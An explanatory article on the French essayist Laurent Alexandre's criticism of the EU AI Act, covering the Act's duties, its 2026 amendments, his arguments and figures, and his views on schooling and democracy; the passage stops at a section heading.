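# Laurent Alexandre's criticism of the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

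## Who Laurent Alexandre is and what the AI Act does

Laurent Alexandre (born 1960) is a French urological surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist. He made his money with the health website Doctissimo and became known for books and talks predicting that artificial intelligence will soon overtake the human brain. He criticizes the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, as a gift to big American technology companies. The Act sets duties according to the risk of a use or model. It bans a few practices, attaches conditions to others and leaves most AI alone. EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026, and its heaviest duties do not yet apply.

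### Career and books

Alexandre qualified as a surgeon but practised only briefly. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, he then studied at Sciences Po, the business school HEC, where he took an MBA, and finally ENA, the college that trained France's senior civil servants. He skipped the administrative career that usually follows and built Doctissimo, a health site for the general public modelled on an American medical site. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014) dates the founding to 2000, and Aspen France's short biography, *Laurent Alexandre*, describes him as a co-founder.

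The media group Lagardère bought the company in 2008 for 139 million euros, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien. Alexandre kept half, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In a statement of 17 March that year, Lagardère (2008) reported 11.5 million monthly internet visitors including Doctissimo's, compared with 7.4 million in January. Alexandre bought the Belgian genome-sequencing firm DNAVision in 2010 and a stake in the business newspaper *La Tribune* in 2013. He invested in start-ups and wrote a column for the weekly *L'Express*. His first essay on technology, *La mort de la mort* ("the death of death"), came out in 2011. Some of these biographies also call him a neurobiologist, but none lists work in AI research or law.

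He still appears regularly in the French media. In November 2025 he told medical students, in What's Up Doc's *Dr Laurent Alexandre : « Les études de médecine ne servent à rien »* (2025), to stay out of medical school because they would lose ten years of their lives. In August 2026 he defended the medical booking company Doctolib, whose AI research programme uses personal data, saying on the radio in RTL's *Doctolib est meilleur en cybersécurité que l'État* (2026) that it is better at cybersecurity than the state.

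Most of what Alexandre says about AI draws on his 2017 book *La guerre des intelligences* ("the war of the intelligences"). In it he argues that machine intelligence will become plentiful and cheap while human intelligence stays slow and expensive to produce, because it takes thirty years to train an engineer or a radiologist and a few hours to educate an AI. He also argues that schools are still preparing children for yesterday's jobs. After ChatGPT came out, he reworked the book as *La guerre des intelligences : à l'heure de ChatGPT* (2023), which is over 130 pages longer than the first edition.

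He summarized the argument in a 2023 essay for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, a French political journal. He called schooling an outdated technology and pointed to France's attempt to improve it. The state had halved the size of first-year primary classes in its poorest districts, at great cost, and pupils gained 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics. He accused the government of total denial, citing a minister's remark in February 2023 that ChatGPT was only "an approximate parrot". Because he also holds that genes determine more than half of a person's intelligence, he expects society to turn to neuro-enhancement, the use of brain implants and other technology to raise mental ability.

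In the same essay, Alexandre gave GPT-4 a verbal IQ of 155 and said ChatGPT's score was rising by three points a month, without naming a source for either figure. In Agence Europe's *La guerre des intelligences*, Olivier Jehin called the 2023 edition of Alexandre's book well worth reading and agreed that Europe is far behind in new technologies, but he complained that Alexandre often argues from insufficient or inadequate data. In *La Guerre des Intelligences*, the neuroradiologist Luc Picard (2018) was gentler about the first edition but also warned against taking all of its arguments literally. Picard highlighted Alexandre's line that when a technology appears, the Americans turn it into a business, the Chinese copy it and the Europeans regulate it. Alexandre published that in 2017, more than three years before the European Commission proposed an AI law.

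### What the Act contains

The Act deals mainly with two kinds of company. A *provider* develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work, as a bank or a hospital might. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the Act applies to firms anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. It also covers a foreign firm that keeps its system abroad if people in the EU use the output. Google and the French start-up Mistral both have to comply, so if the Act favours American companies, it does not do so by exempting them.

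The AI Act bans the practices at the top of its risk scale. Nobody may sell or use AI in the EU for social scoring, for manipulating people in ways that cause them serious harm, or for exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public places only in narrow cases.

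High-risk systems rank below the banned ones, and companies may sell them only under set conditions. One group is AI used in areas the Act lists as sensitive. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the main ones: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The other group is AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, or AI that is itself such a product. AI in this second group counts as high-risk only if the product needs an outside safety check.

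Transparency duties apply across these categories. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act because a single model can end up inside thousands of products. The provider must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing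 operations.

Fines under the AI Act depend on the offence and the size of the company. The maximum is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and 15 million euros or 3% for breaking most other duties. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one. A start-up with 2 million euros in sales that neglects its duties for high-risk systems therefore risks at most 60,000 euros, while a company with 300 billion euros in sales risks up to 9 billion.

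### One case: a tool that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical firm of thirty people in Lyon sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The software counts as high-risk under the AI Act because recruitment is on the list of sensitive areas and the software profiles individuals. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act, including the firm's obligations, with the 2026 changes marked in colour.

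The firm must first work out how the tool could harm people, for instance by ranking women lower for technical jobs, then reduce those risks and keep the analysis up to date for as long as the product is on sale. It must also check that its training data are relevant and representative enough for the purpose, and look for bias in them. Looking for bias can require data on ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law normally bars firms from using. The Act permits the firm to use such data only if no other data will do, and the firm must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

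The tool must also keep logs automatically, reach a suitable level of accuracy and resist tampering. Its design must let a recruiter understand a ranking and overrule it. The firm must write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for its customers, and run a quality management system. For a hiring tool, it can then assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. It signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the product in an EU database. After the launch, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents.

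The employer that buys the tool has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the tool.

An American competitor selling to the same French employers must do all of this too, and must also appoint a representative in the EU. Because the Lyon firm is small, it gets a shorter form for the technical documentation, a simpler quality system, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. But much of the compliance cost, meaning what a company spends to meet the rules and show that it has, is the same whether the tool has ten customers or ten thousand.

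### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The proposal fitted the AI of its day, which mostly did one job at a time. Rémi Bourgeot made this point in an interview published as The Conference Board's *Regulating AI Without Hindering Open Source Boom*, saying that the drafters had started from separate specialities within AI, from spam filters to facial recognition, each with its own level of risk. A model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer program is hard to classify this way.

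In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for binding duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. *Artificial intelligence*, a paper by Bianchini and Ancona (2023) for the Fondation Robert Schuman dated 28 November, described a law still being negotiated by institutions with diverging positions. The negotiators reached a deal in December that kept the binding duties and reserved the strictest for the most powerful models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were to begin applying in stages up to August 2027.

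The EU later changed that schedule. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, and the part on AI became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. In the preamble, Parliament and Council concede that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" because the national authorities and the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. They left the substance of the high-risk duties largely in place.

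The dates now run as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; a duty to support staff knowledge of AI, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models (models already on the market have until August 2027) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
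| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; the marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the listed areas, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

In December 2026, the bans, the transparency duties and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk duties do not. The two new bans cover AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

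The Omnibus also extended several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger companies, moved AI in machinery to the separate law on machines, and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to investigate and fine. It did not change the core duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

The firm in Lyon may escape the new duties even after the delay ends. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how many software companies can go years without making such a change.

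Alexandre made his main remarks on the Act well before any of this, in an interview published by Revue Politique et Parlementaire as *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in early 2024, because he gives a full-year total for rocket launches in 2023 and mentions Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which both appeared in the last two months of that year. By then the negotiators had agreed on the substance of the law, including the duties for general-purpose models, but it was not yet in force. His verdict was therefore a forecast, mostly in the future tense. It was also based on the original timetable, under which the high-risk duties would have started in August 2026.

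## What Alexandre says against the AI Act and European rule-making

Alexandre's direct criticism of the AI Act is three sentences long. In his interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire, probably from early 2024, Paul Lusseau asked him about the Act. He answered that it is a blessing for American companies and will widen the gap between California and Europe. He said America will remain the world leader in AI while Europe regulates and "castrates" its innovators. He called the Act an immense gift to Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. He did not mention any particular duty in the law or any European company that it would hurt, and Lusseau moved on to the next question.

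This section has to draw Alexandre's reasons from his other answers and from things he said elsewhere, in one case years earlier and about a different law.

### From regulation to dependence

When Lusseau asked earlier about the funding of European tech, Alexandre said it falls far short of American and Chinese levels because Europe is interested only in regulating technology. He called regulation Europe's industrial specialization and said Europe is the world champion at it but produces very little new technology.

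Alexandre thinks Europe has talent, and he sees Mistral as evidence of France's research potential. But he says the French state underfunds public research, and that Google pays young AI specialists at least ten times as much as French public laboratories do. In his view, Europe already invests too little, and the Act then restrains its innovators while the Americans carry on, so the gap grows and Europe keeps consuming technology made elsewhere.

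Alexandre explains the last step of his argument, from buying technology to losing power, more clearly in his 2023 book. He wrote that Europe "will be a geopolitical dwarf because it is becoming a technological dwarf" (translation by Agence Europe). He argued that low growth would leave Europe unable to pay the tens of billions of euros its cyber-security would take, and that France alone could not protect the continent against the United States and China. He compared Europe's position to Africa's in the 19th century and predicted that the winners of the knowledge economy would carve Europe up.

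American companies have to comply too, so Alexandre's argument depends on the same rule costing European firms more. He does not explain in the interview why it would. Nvidia fits his list least well because it mainly sells chips, so its gain would have to be indirect, for instance through American customers who grow faster than European ones.

### The same complaint about the GDPR

He had given such a reason before, when discussing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Alain Bloëdt, editor-in-chief of *The Progressive Post*, interviewed him about Europe and the American technology giants. The undated interview is probably from spring 2018, because Alexandre speaks of the GDPR as still to come and the two discuss a tax on digital companies that the Commission had proposed.

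Alexandre told Bloëdt that the GDPR would hinder European companies more than any American or Chinese giant. He said the giants have "an army of lawyers and lobbyists" and will survive. In other words, the fixed cost of compliance is a smaller burden for them.

He also said that AI learns from mountains of data and that whoever holds the data is the new master of the world economy. He expected the GDPR to worsen Europe's underdevelopment in this area. He did not explain why, though a law that limits the collection of personal data plausibly does more harm to firms that have yet to collect any. Five years later, he was still writing in his book that Europe lacks the gigantic databases needed to train AI.

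Alexandre may well believe that the lawyers argument applies to the AI Act, but it was Georg Ringe, a professor of corporate law at the University of Hamburg, who made that case. Ringe told Fortune (2023) that "the Googles of this world" have an armada of lawyers and will cope, while start-ups may think twice about doing anything in Europe. The final Act's concessions to small firms weaken that argument but do not eliminate it. Ringe also saw a possible advantage in regulating first, since the GDPR had inspired similar laws in many countries. Alexandre does not consider that possibility in either interview.

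Alexandre also wanted Europe to act against the tech giants. In 2018 he said it should take direct action to make them pay tax, though he added that this would not solve the real problem, which was that Europe had no equivalent companies. In the 2023 book he accused Western governments and the Commission of shirking their responsibilities by asking platforms to police themselves against fake news. He thought this amounted to making Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google "editors-in-chief of the world". He was objecting to too little public control over their companies, both of which he names as winners from the AI Act.

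### What he blames on other things

In the interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Alexandre put little of the blame for Europe's lag in AI on the Act. Lusseau first asked whether European politicians would relax their rules on AI ethics and whether that would help innovation. Alexandre answered neither question and said that Europe is incapable of keeping up with North America. When Lusseau later asked whether Europe is too attached to ethics, Alexandre replied that the main problem is its lack of a geopolitical vision, and that Europe has not understood that a huge battle for control of AI is under way.

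His example was the rocket maker Ariane, which was once the leader in launching satellites. Elon Musk's company crushed it while Europe kept a form of management that Alexandre called completely idiotic. He blamed the managers and the governments behind them, and did not mention any regulation.

Alexandre also put some of the blame on public opinion. He described the European public and the European Parliament as technophobic, and Europe as the continent most eager to shrink its economy. He had been more sympathetic when speaking to Bloëdt, saying that citizens want the welfare state to protect them more and don't want more competition. But he warned that there will be no welfare state if Europe becomes a digital colony. He faulted both political camps, saying that the right fears what AI and biology will do to human reproduction, while the left dislikes an industry that produces billionaires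 and threatens the trade unions.

Alexandre said the Act will *widen* the gap, which means the gap already existed. Before the Act was in force, he described the AI battle as lost, along with those over genetically modified crops, biotechnology and cloud computing. The only field he exempts from this list of defeats is aeronautics, one of the most tightly regulated industries. By his own account, then, repealing the Act would still leave Europe with underpaid researchers and a hostile public.

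Alexandre spoke in Paris on 19 June 2023, five days after the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, at a conference held by a foundation close to the Rassemblement National, the French far-right party. The Patriots for Europe Foundation published the proceedings as *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025). Other speakers attacked EU rules at length, but Alexandre never mentioned the Act in his published talk or the debate that followed. He asked whether the EU protects France against decline relative to China or holds it back in the technological struggle, and left the question open.

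When the moderator asked whether Europe could still catch up, he said that catching up is always possible but takes work. He called for more money for research, better pay for scientists and a change of mind on the French left, which he accused of going from champion of science to its enemy. He rejected a ban on AI, joking that it would leave French children with Mandarin as their first language and French as an optional regional one. He was much more hopeful than he would be a few months later. Mistral had just raised 105 million euros, and he estimated that at least ten of the world's fifty best specialists in large language models were French.

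### His figures

Alexandre gives no source for any of the figures he uses to support his financial argument, so they should count as his own estimates.

In the Revue interview, Alexandre put French research and development spending at 2.2% of GDP, against 5% in South Korea and Israel. In Paris he had given the same figure for France, but 4 to 5% for those two countries and 3.1% for both the United States and Germany. The German figure weakens his argument, because Germany is under the same EU law as France and, by his count, spends as large a share of its GDP on research as the United States. Low spending is therefore a failing of France, and perhaps of other countries, but not of Europe as a whole, and EU regulation does not explain it.

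These percentages also cover research of every kind, so a country could spend 5% of its GDP on research and have almost no AI industry.

He then compared Amazon with the CNRS, France's national research organization. He said Amazon spends more than 70 billion dollars a year on research and development, twenty times the CNRS budget. That implies a CNRS budget of about 3.5 billion, ignoring the difference between dollars and euros. The two are hard to compare, because Amazon develops products for its own shops and data centres, while the CNRS also funds archaeology and particle physics. Comparing Amazon's AI spending with that of European companies would be a better measure of how far Europe lags in AI.

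Alexandre said that a young AI specialist at the CNRS or at INRIA, the national computer science institute, earns 3,500 euros a month net, while Google pays at least ten times more, which would be at least 420,000 euros a year. The contrast he drew in Paris was larger, with a very good specialist in a public laboratory earning under 4,000 euros a month and the greatest French specialists in language models earning at least a million a year. That second comparison sets ordinary public salaries against the pay of a few stars, so it exaggerates what a typical researcher would gain by leaving. Even a much smaller pay gap would be enough to draw people away, but the gap has nothing to do with the AI Act.

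His space figures are the weakest. He compared three European rocket launches in 2023 with the "hundreds of satellites" launched by Musk. SpaceX is far ahead on any count, but one rocket can carry dozens of satellites, so this comparison does not show by how much.

### The open letter of June 2023

Eleven days after the Paris talk, a group of executives published an open letter against the draft Act. The signatories include "Laurent Alexandre, NBIC Finance, CEO". AP's *Company executives urge Europe to rethink its world-leading AI rules* (2023) dates the letter to Friday 30 June and reports over 150 signatories.

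The signatory is very probably the surgeon, but there is no firm proof. NBIC stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which are his subjects, and Le Quotidien du Médecin describes him as an investor in start-ups, though it does not name NBIC Finance. It is also unclear where the letter was first published. According to Techzine's *150 European companies write open letter on dangers of AI Act*, the Financial Times had already read it. The German news service Table.Media posted a German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), and an English version circulated on a French software developers' forum. Both versions carry his name.

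The signatories objected mainly to Parliament's plan to regulate foundation models (an older name for general-purpose AI models) heavily, whatever their use. They predicted disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and expected innovative companies to move abroad and investors to pull out of European AI. They said this would create a "critical productivity gap" between the two sides of the Atlantic.

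They called the need for proper regulation undeniable and wanted the law to set out broad principles, graded by risk. An EU-level expert body would apply these principles in dialogue with business and adjust them as the technology and its dangers became clearer. They also wanted binding rules shared with the United States. The English version lists a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release as requirements that "must be enforced". The German version is softer. Its list begins with transparency, and it describes the items as aspects that must of course be examined.

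Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian member of Parliament who was co-leading work on the Act, told AP he was convinced the signatories had not read the text. He said it already contained their only concrete suggestions: industry-led standards, a seat for industry in governance and a light regime based on transparency. He had a point about the standards, but he did not answer the signatories' main objection, which was to writing detailed duties for these models into law at all.

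The interview is much harsher than the letter. The executives called for a "proportionate" law, while Alexandre spoke of castration and masochism and conceded nothing to the case for regulating. The difference may be partly due to timing, since the signatories had largely lost the fight over general-purpose models by the time of the interview, and it is surely partly due to his style. A signature on a collective text is also weak evidence of what one signatory thinks, since he presumably accepted wording that others had drafted. If the signature is his, he was willing in mid-2023 to support a demand for a better AI law, and calling the eventual law a gift to America does not contradict that.

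The letter does not describe the Act as a gift, either. The executives feared losses for Europe but named no American winners, and they noted that many major American players had made similar proposals. One signatory was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. It would be odd for him to campaign against an immense gift to his employer, unless he was thinking of European research or did not see the Act as a gift.

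### Since the Act came into force

No statement by Alexandre on the Digital Omnibus has turned up, nor any on the AI Act or the GDPR after the Revue interview. He publishes and speaks so often that some may well exist. It would be useful to know whether he thinks the delay to the high-risk duties has helped Europe recover anything it has lost to the Americans.

His more recent interviews are mostly about French institutions. Talking to 21News, a Belgian news site, about a book he wrote with the essayist Olivier Babeau, he attacked universities for failing to prepare students for AI. The journalist's introduction mentions Europe's irreversible marginalization and its digital colonization. In *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, an interview about his book on the 2027 French presidential election, he called for dismissing every senior civil servant who does not understand AI. He had told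 Bloëdt much the same in 2018, saying that Europe needed a new elite and wondering why anyone who could earn millions in AI would want to sit in the European Parliament.

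## What he wants governed: work, education and democracy

Alexandre wants governments to do a great deal about AI, but nearly all his demands concern what children learn, how adults work and who holds office. In the Revue Politique et Parlementaire interview where he called the AI Act a gift to American companies, he predicted that AI would overtake the human brain in 1,000 to 2,000 days at most. He said society had to start preparing at once or there would be a serious political and social accident.

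### The forecast and the moratorium

If Alexandre gave the interview between January and March 2024, the 1,000 days end between late September and late December 2026, and the 2,000 days between late June and late September 2029. The 1,000-day mark has either just passed or is a few weeks away.

He did not say what would count as overtaking the brain, so the forecast is hard to check. In his Paris talk of June 2023 he had defined artificial general intelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every dimension, which is a demanding test. But in the same talk he said GPT-4 had a higher verbal IQ than 99.989% of French people, and by that measure the machine had won before he made the forecast. (He put the number of French people still ahead of it at 20,000, while his own percentage implies about 7,500.)

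His timetable had shortened quickly. He told Miailhe (2018), in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, that no technology had ever divided its experts so much and that hostile AI might emerge in 20, 200 or 2,000 years. In Paris he set out four scenarios, from a halt at roughly GPT-4's level to a superintelligence, which he said OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, expected before 2032. A few months later he gave a single deadline and did not mention a halt.

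In the Revue interview, Alexandre agreed that AI is moving too fast, above all for politicians, but he doubted that anyone could slow it down. He said that many of those calling for a moratorium, an agreed pause in the development of advanced AI, had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up. His example was Elon Musk, who trailed Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4. He also found Musk illogical for warning that AI might crush humanity while planning an even more intelligent AI to protect it.

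These are reasons to distrust Musk, but a competitor can propose a good idea for selfish reasons. Alexandre had given Miailhe a better argument in 2018, saying that competition between companies and between states makes it impossible to stop AI research. Musk had just called for strong American regulation, and several Silicon Valley executives had replied that this would leave the field open for China. Alexandre made the same point about a ban when he joked in Paris about French children learning Mandarin first. In his 2023 book, he extends the argument to weapons, writing that disarming in the age of AI would mean "guaranteed colonisation", in Agence Europe's translation.

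The argument works against a pause by one country or continent, but is weaker against an agreement that China also signs and that others can verify. Alexandre told Miailhe that AI regulation would become a fundamental issue in international law, but he did not explore what such an agreement might look like.

### Work without a universal income

Alexandre expects AI to push a large part of the population to the margins. He calls this "gilet-jaunisation", after the yellow vests, the French protest movement that began in 2018. Earlier that year he had been calmer, telling Miailhe that the fear of robots taking people's jobs was irrational in the short term, because versatile robots would not be common before 2030 and nobody can foresee the occupations that a new technology creates. He said that in 1930 the mayor of Palo Alto, which later became the centre of Silicon Valley, had begged President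 Hoover to regulate the technology that was going to destroy American jobs.

By the time of the Paris conference, he was much more worried. The Identity and Democracy Foundation (now the Patriots for Europe Foundation) organised the conference, and Jordan Bardella, president of the Rassemblement National, gave the closing speech.

The published proceedings mix Alexandre's words with the editors'. A caption beside his talk reports Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, five months after he spoke, and one passage sets out the party's line on transhumanism and same-sex marriage. A list of possible responses to AI describes neuro-enhancement as not a viable solution for humanity's future, which fits badly with his prediction elsewhere that society will adopt it. His answers in the debate are safer to quote because they are attributed to him by name.

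The moderator asked him there about IBM, which had frozen hiring for administrative jobs because it expected AI to replace 30% of them. Alexandre replied by attacking the idea of a universal income for everyone less intelligent than GPT-5. He attributed the idea to Silicon Valley, and to Altman in particular, and called it a political nightmare. He could not accept a life in which people leave school, go straight onto a universal income and stay on it until they enter a care home.

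Alexandre's objection to a universal income is about power and dignity. He did not discuss what it would cost or whether people would stop working. He had explained part of the objection to Miailhe. A popular proposal at the time would have let machines handle the data while humans specialised in care and kindness. Alexandre answered that specialising in what one does best is dangerous if it means giving up the source of power. He compared it to a country whose arms industry makes firecrackers in the age of the atomic bomb.

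Alexandre instead wants everyone to learn to use the tools. When he asked the Paris audience who used GPT-4, he counted just under a quarter of the room and said it should be 100% the next day. He wanted children to spend at least an hour a day on it. He said companies had to adopt it too, because a firm whose managers need three days to do what GPT-5 would do in twelve seconds was bound to go bankrupt.

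But he also said in the debate that using GPT-4 well is as hard as the mathematics needed to get into the École Polytechnique, France's most selective engineering school. If that is true, most people will never use it well, and the state will have to support many of them in some other way. He had told Miailhe that the least gifted would be in great difficulty and would need help, but he did not say what kind.

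### Schools, and Olivier Rey's objection

When Miailhe summed up Alexandre's programme as freeing the data market and thoroughly changing education and training, Alexandre answered "exactly" and added that it had to happen across Europe. In Paris, the mathematician and philosopher Olivier Rey took the opposite view on schools. He accepted that a country that falls behind in AI will end up dominated, as China was in the 19th century, but he thought children must grow up away from AI to use it well as adults.

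His reason was that people develop their minds by using them, and a machine that does the work too early prevents this. He quoted the philosopher Simone Weil, who thought the main purpose of education was to train attention. He pointed to technology-free schools in Silicon Valley, Chinese limits on young people's screen time and Sweden's retreat from digital teaching. As an examiner for the École Polytechnique, he had seen Chinese and Vietnamese candidates overtake the French, and he credited their old-fashioned schooling. He thought digital tools widen intellectual inequality by helping people who are already strong and harming those who are weak.

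He also told the audience that he had asked ChatGPT for Fermat's "middle theorem", which does not exist. ChatGPT produced a theorem stating that a prime number always lies between two consecutive whole numbers. A pupil needs some arithmetic to see that this is absurd.

Alexandre said Rey had misunderstood him and that he was not proposing twelve hours a day of TikTok. He wanted children to have a broad general education as well as a good command of the tools, and he quoted Charles de Gaulle, who wrote in 1934 that general culture is the school of command. He said that training narrow specialists would be suicidal because technical knowledge now lasts less than five years on average. He dismissed the technology-free schools as a tiny minority whose importance people had exaggerated.

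The two men agreed more than they seemed to, since both wanted children to read widely and think for themselves. They disagreed about when children should start using AI and what they should learn first. Alexandre's point about the Silicon Valley schools is fair, but he did not answer Rey's main claim, that early and constant use of AI keeps children from developing the abilities they will need to judge it. Rey's evidence was mostly anecdotal, and neither man cited a study of children using ChatGPT.

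Alexandre had himself doubted that education could do the job. In February 2019 he told Bloëdt, in *The management of intellectual inequalities is the greatest challenge*, that the belief that school could reduce intellectual inequality was well-meaning but false. He said governments can redistribute money but not IQ points. He wanted far more research into teaching, noting that the world had spent over 100 billion dollars on breast cancer research alone since 1960. The two positions are compatible if teaching people to use a tool is easier than making them more intelligent. But he also warned Bloëdt that relearning everything every seven years would be very daunting for the less gifted, and the five-year figure he gave in Paris makes that problem worse.

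His book with Olivier Babeau, *Ne faites plus d'études* ("stop studying"), takes his criticism of universities further. Alexandre told 21News that universities have admitted young people who were not clever or brave enough to be there. He said that if he were 18, he would launch a start-up immediately. According to the interviewer's introduction, he calls for self-teaching, very short courses and fluency with AI tools. This advice best suits confident, well-informed students, who were not the ones he worried about in 2019.

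### The National Assembly hearing

France's National Assembly has heard him on the subject. *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into AI in education and culture, lists him and Babeau at a round table with the philosopher and former education minister Luc Ferry. The list gives no dates, but Mind Map IA, a website with an anonymous summary of a video clip from the hearing, gives the date as 7 April 2026.

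According to that summary, Alexandre urged the members to stop denying how powerful AI is and said that it already outperforms experts at several intellectual tasks, most visibly programming. He also criticised Luc Julia, Renault's chief scientist, for being too reassuring. The summary is weak evidence for his exact words, but the views it reports match what he has been saying since 2023.

The inquiry also heard Rey, but its recommendations are closer to Alexandre's view on when children should start using AI. French pupils can now use generative AI in class from the *quatrième*, at about 13, according to LCP's *IA et éducation* (2026). Chudeau and Calvez would lower this to the *sixième*, at about 11, and consider supervised use in primary school. They also recommend compulsory AI training for teachers and all university students. But they want to reform schools and universities, whereas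 Alexandre and Babeau tell young people to avoid long courses altogether.

### Democracy

In his 2019 writings, Alexandre describes AI as a threat to democracy. In *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* ("Will AI kill democracy too?"), Alexandre and Copé (2019) each wrote a separate text. According to the publisher's description, Alexandre argues that the internet, once expected to spread democracy, has become a major tool of disinformation and police control. The centre-right politician Jean-François Copé replies that politics must regulate humanity's new powers, with precise measures on genetic manipulation, embryo selection and AI. The book is no evidence that Alexandre shares Copé's call for regulation.

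Alexandre (2019) wrote that spring in *The Progressive Post* article *Le capitalisme cognitif et l'agression de la démocratie* that AI allows new ways of manipulating voters and lets the digital giants, their clients and the intelligence services influence people's minds. Companies build AI almost entirely from data on personal behaviour, which favours the giants and, even more, China's system of social surveillance. He thought AI was giving authoritarian regimes an economic advantage for the first time in modern history.

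He had little faith in law as a defence. The English version, *Cognitive capitalism and the assault on democracy*, calls the ways democracies reach consensus and make laws "slow, archaic and tiresome". He wrote that taxation, competition law and patent law no longer work, and that only brilliant politicians could regulate AI. He argued that voters' demands for lower pay for ministers and senior officials left the best people to the technology companies. He wanted a new political elite and a reinvented capitalism, but did not explain how capitalism should change.

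The 2023 book is a little more concrete. In the passages Agence Europe quotes, Alexandre says that fake news, manipulation and filter bubbles "need new instruments", because a state can watch one television channel but not several million screens each showing different content. He expects journalists to help certify what is real, alongside specialists in neuro-ethics and regulators of brain prostheses. Schools would teach children to avoid internet addiction and protect their free will. So he foresees regulators for at least one kind of product, although he does not say what they would check.

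### Can he want all this and reject the Act?

Wanting society to adapt to a technology is consistent with opposing restrictions on the companies that make it. Better schools, better-paid researchers and more competent ministers would not require any duties on software companies. Alexandre also believes that Europe cannot protect itself with technology it buys from others.

But the AI Act addresses several of the dangers on his list, through its bans on harmful manipulation and social scoring, its transparency duties and its limits on live face recognition. These rules may be weak or badly drafted, but given how much Alexandre fears manipulation and surveillance, one would expect him to say which of them he would keep. He does not do so in any of these texts. His case against a moratorium does not settle the matter either, because the Act does not stop AI research.

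His writings best support the reply that law is too slow, and the Act's history partly supports it too. The Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and the Digital Omnibus has since delayed the high-risk duties in areas such as hiring from just before his 1,000-to-2,000-day window to near the middle of it.

The expectation that AI will soon become far more powerful can also be a reason to regulate early, because its owners would be harder to restrain in five years than they are today. But detailed rules written for today's systems would go out of date sooner. Alexandre does not weigh these two effects against each other.

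Slowness is an even bigger problem for his own programme. A French child who began primary school in September 2023 will be finishing the first year of secondary school when the 2,000 days end. No government could rebuild education and see the results in that time. Saving democracy would also take decades, as he wrote in 2019.

He could also answer that Europe's present leaders are not competent to regulate AI. He complained to Miailhe that Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, had boasted of not owning a smartphone. This is a case for better regulators, and it fits his remark that brilliant politicians could do the job. He would then be objecting to the people who wrote the Act and perhaps to some of its details, though he has not said which ones.

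His position on data is harder to defend. In 2018 he wanted European companies to be free to build, process and make money from huge databases, and he blamed Europe for putting consumer protection first. A year later he warned that AI made from personal data threatens free will. He may think European owners would be safer than American or Chinese ones, but he does not explain why they would be less tempted to manipulate their users.

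## Does regulation hold Europe back in AI? The evidence

Alexandre said the AI Act would widen the gap between Europe and America. Nobody can yet measure whether it has, because the duties for high-risk systems, which are likely to cost companies the most, do not start until December 2027. The evidence so far is indirect: cost estimates, studies of an older EU law, figures on investment and computing power, and statements by people who run or represent AI companies.

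### A fixed cost and two firms

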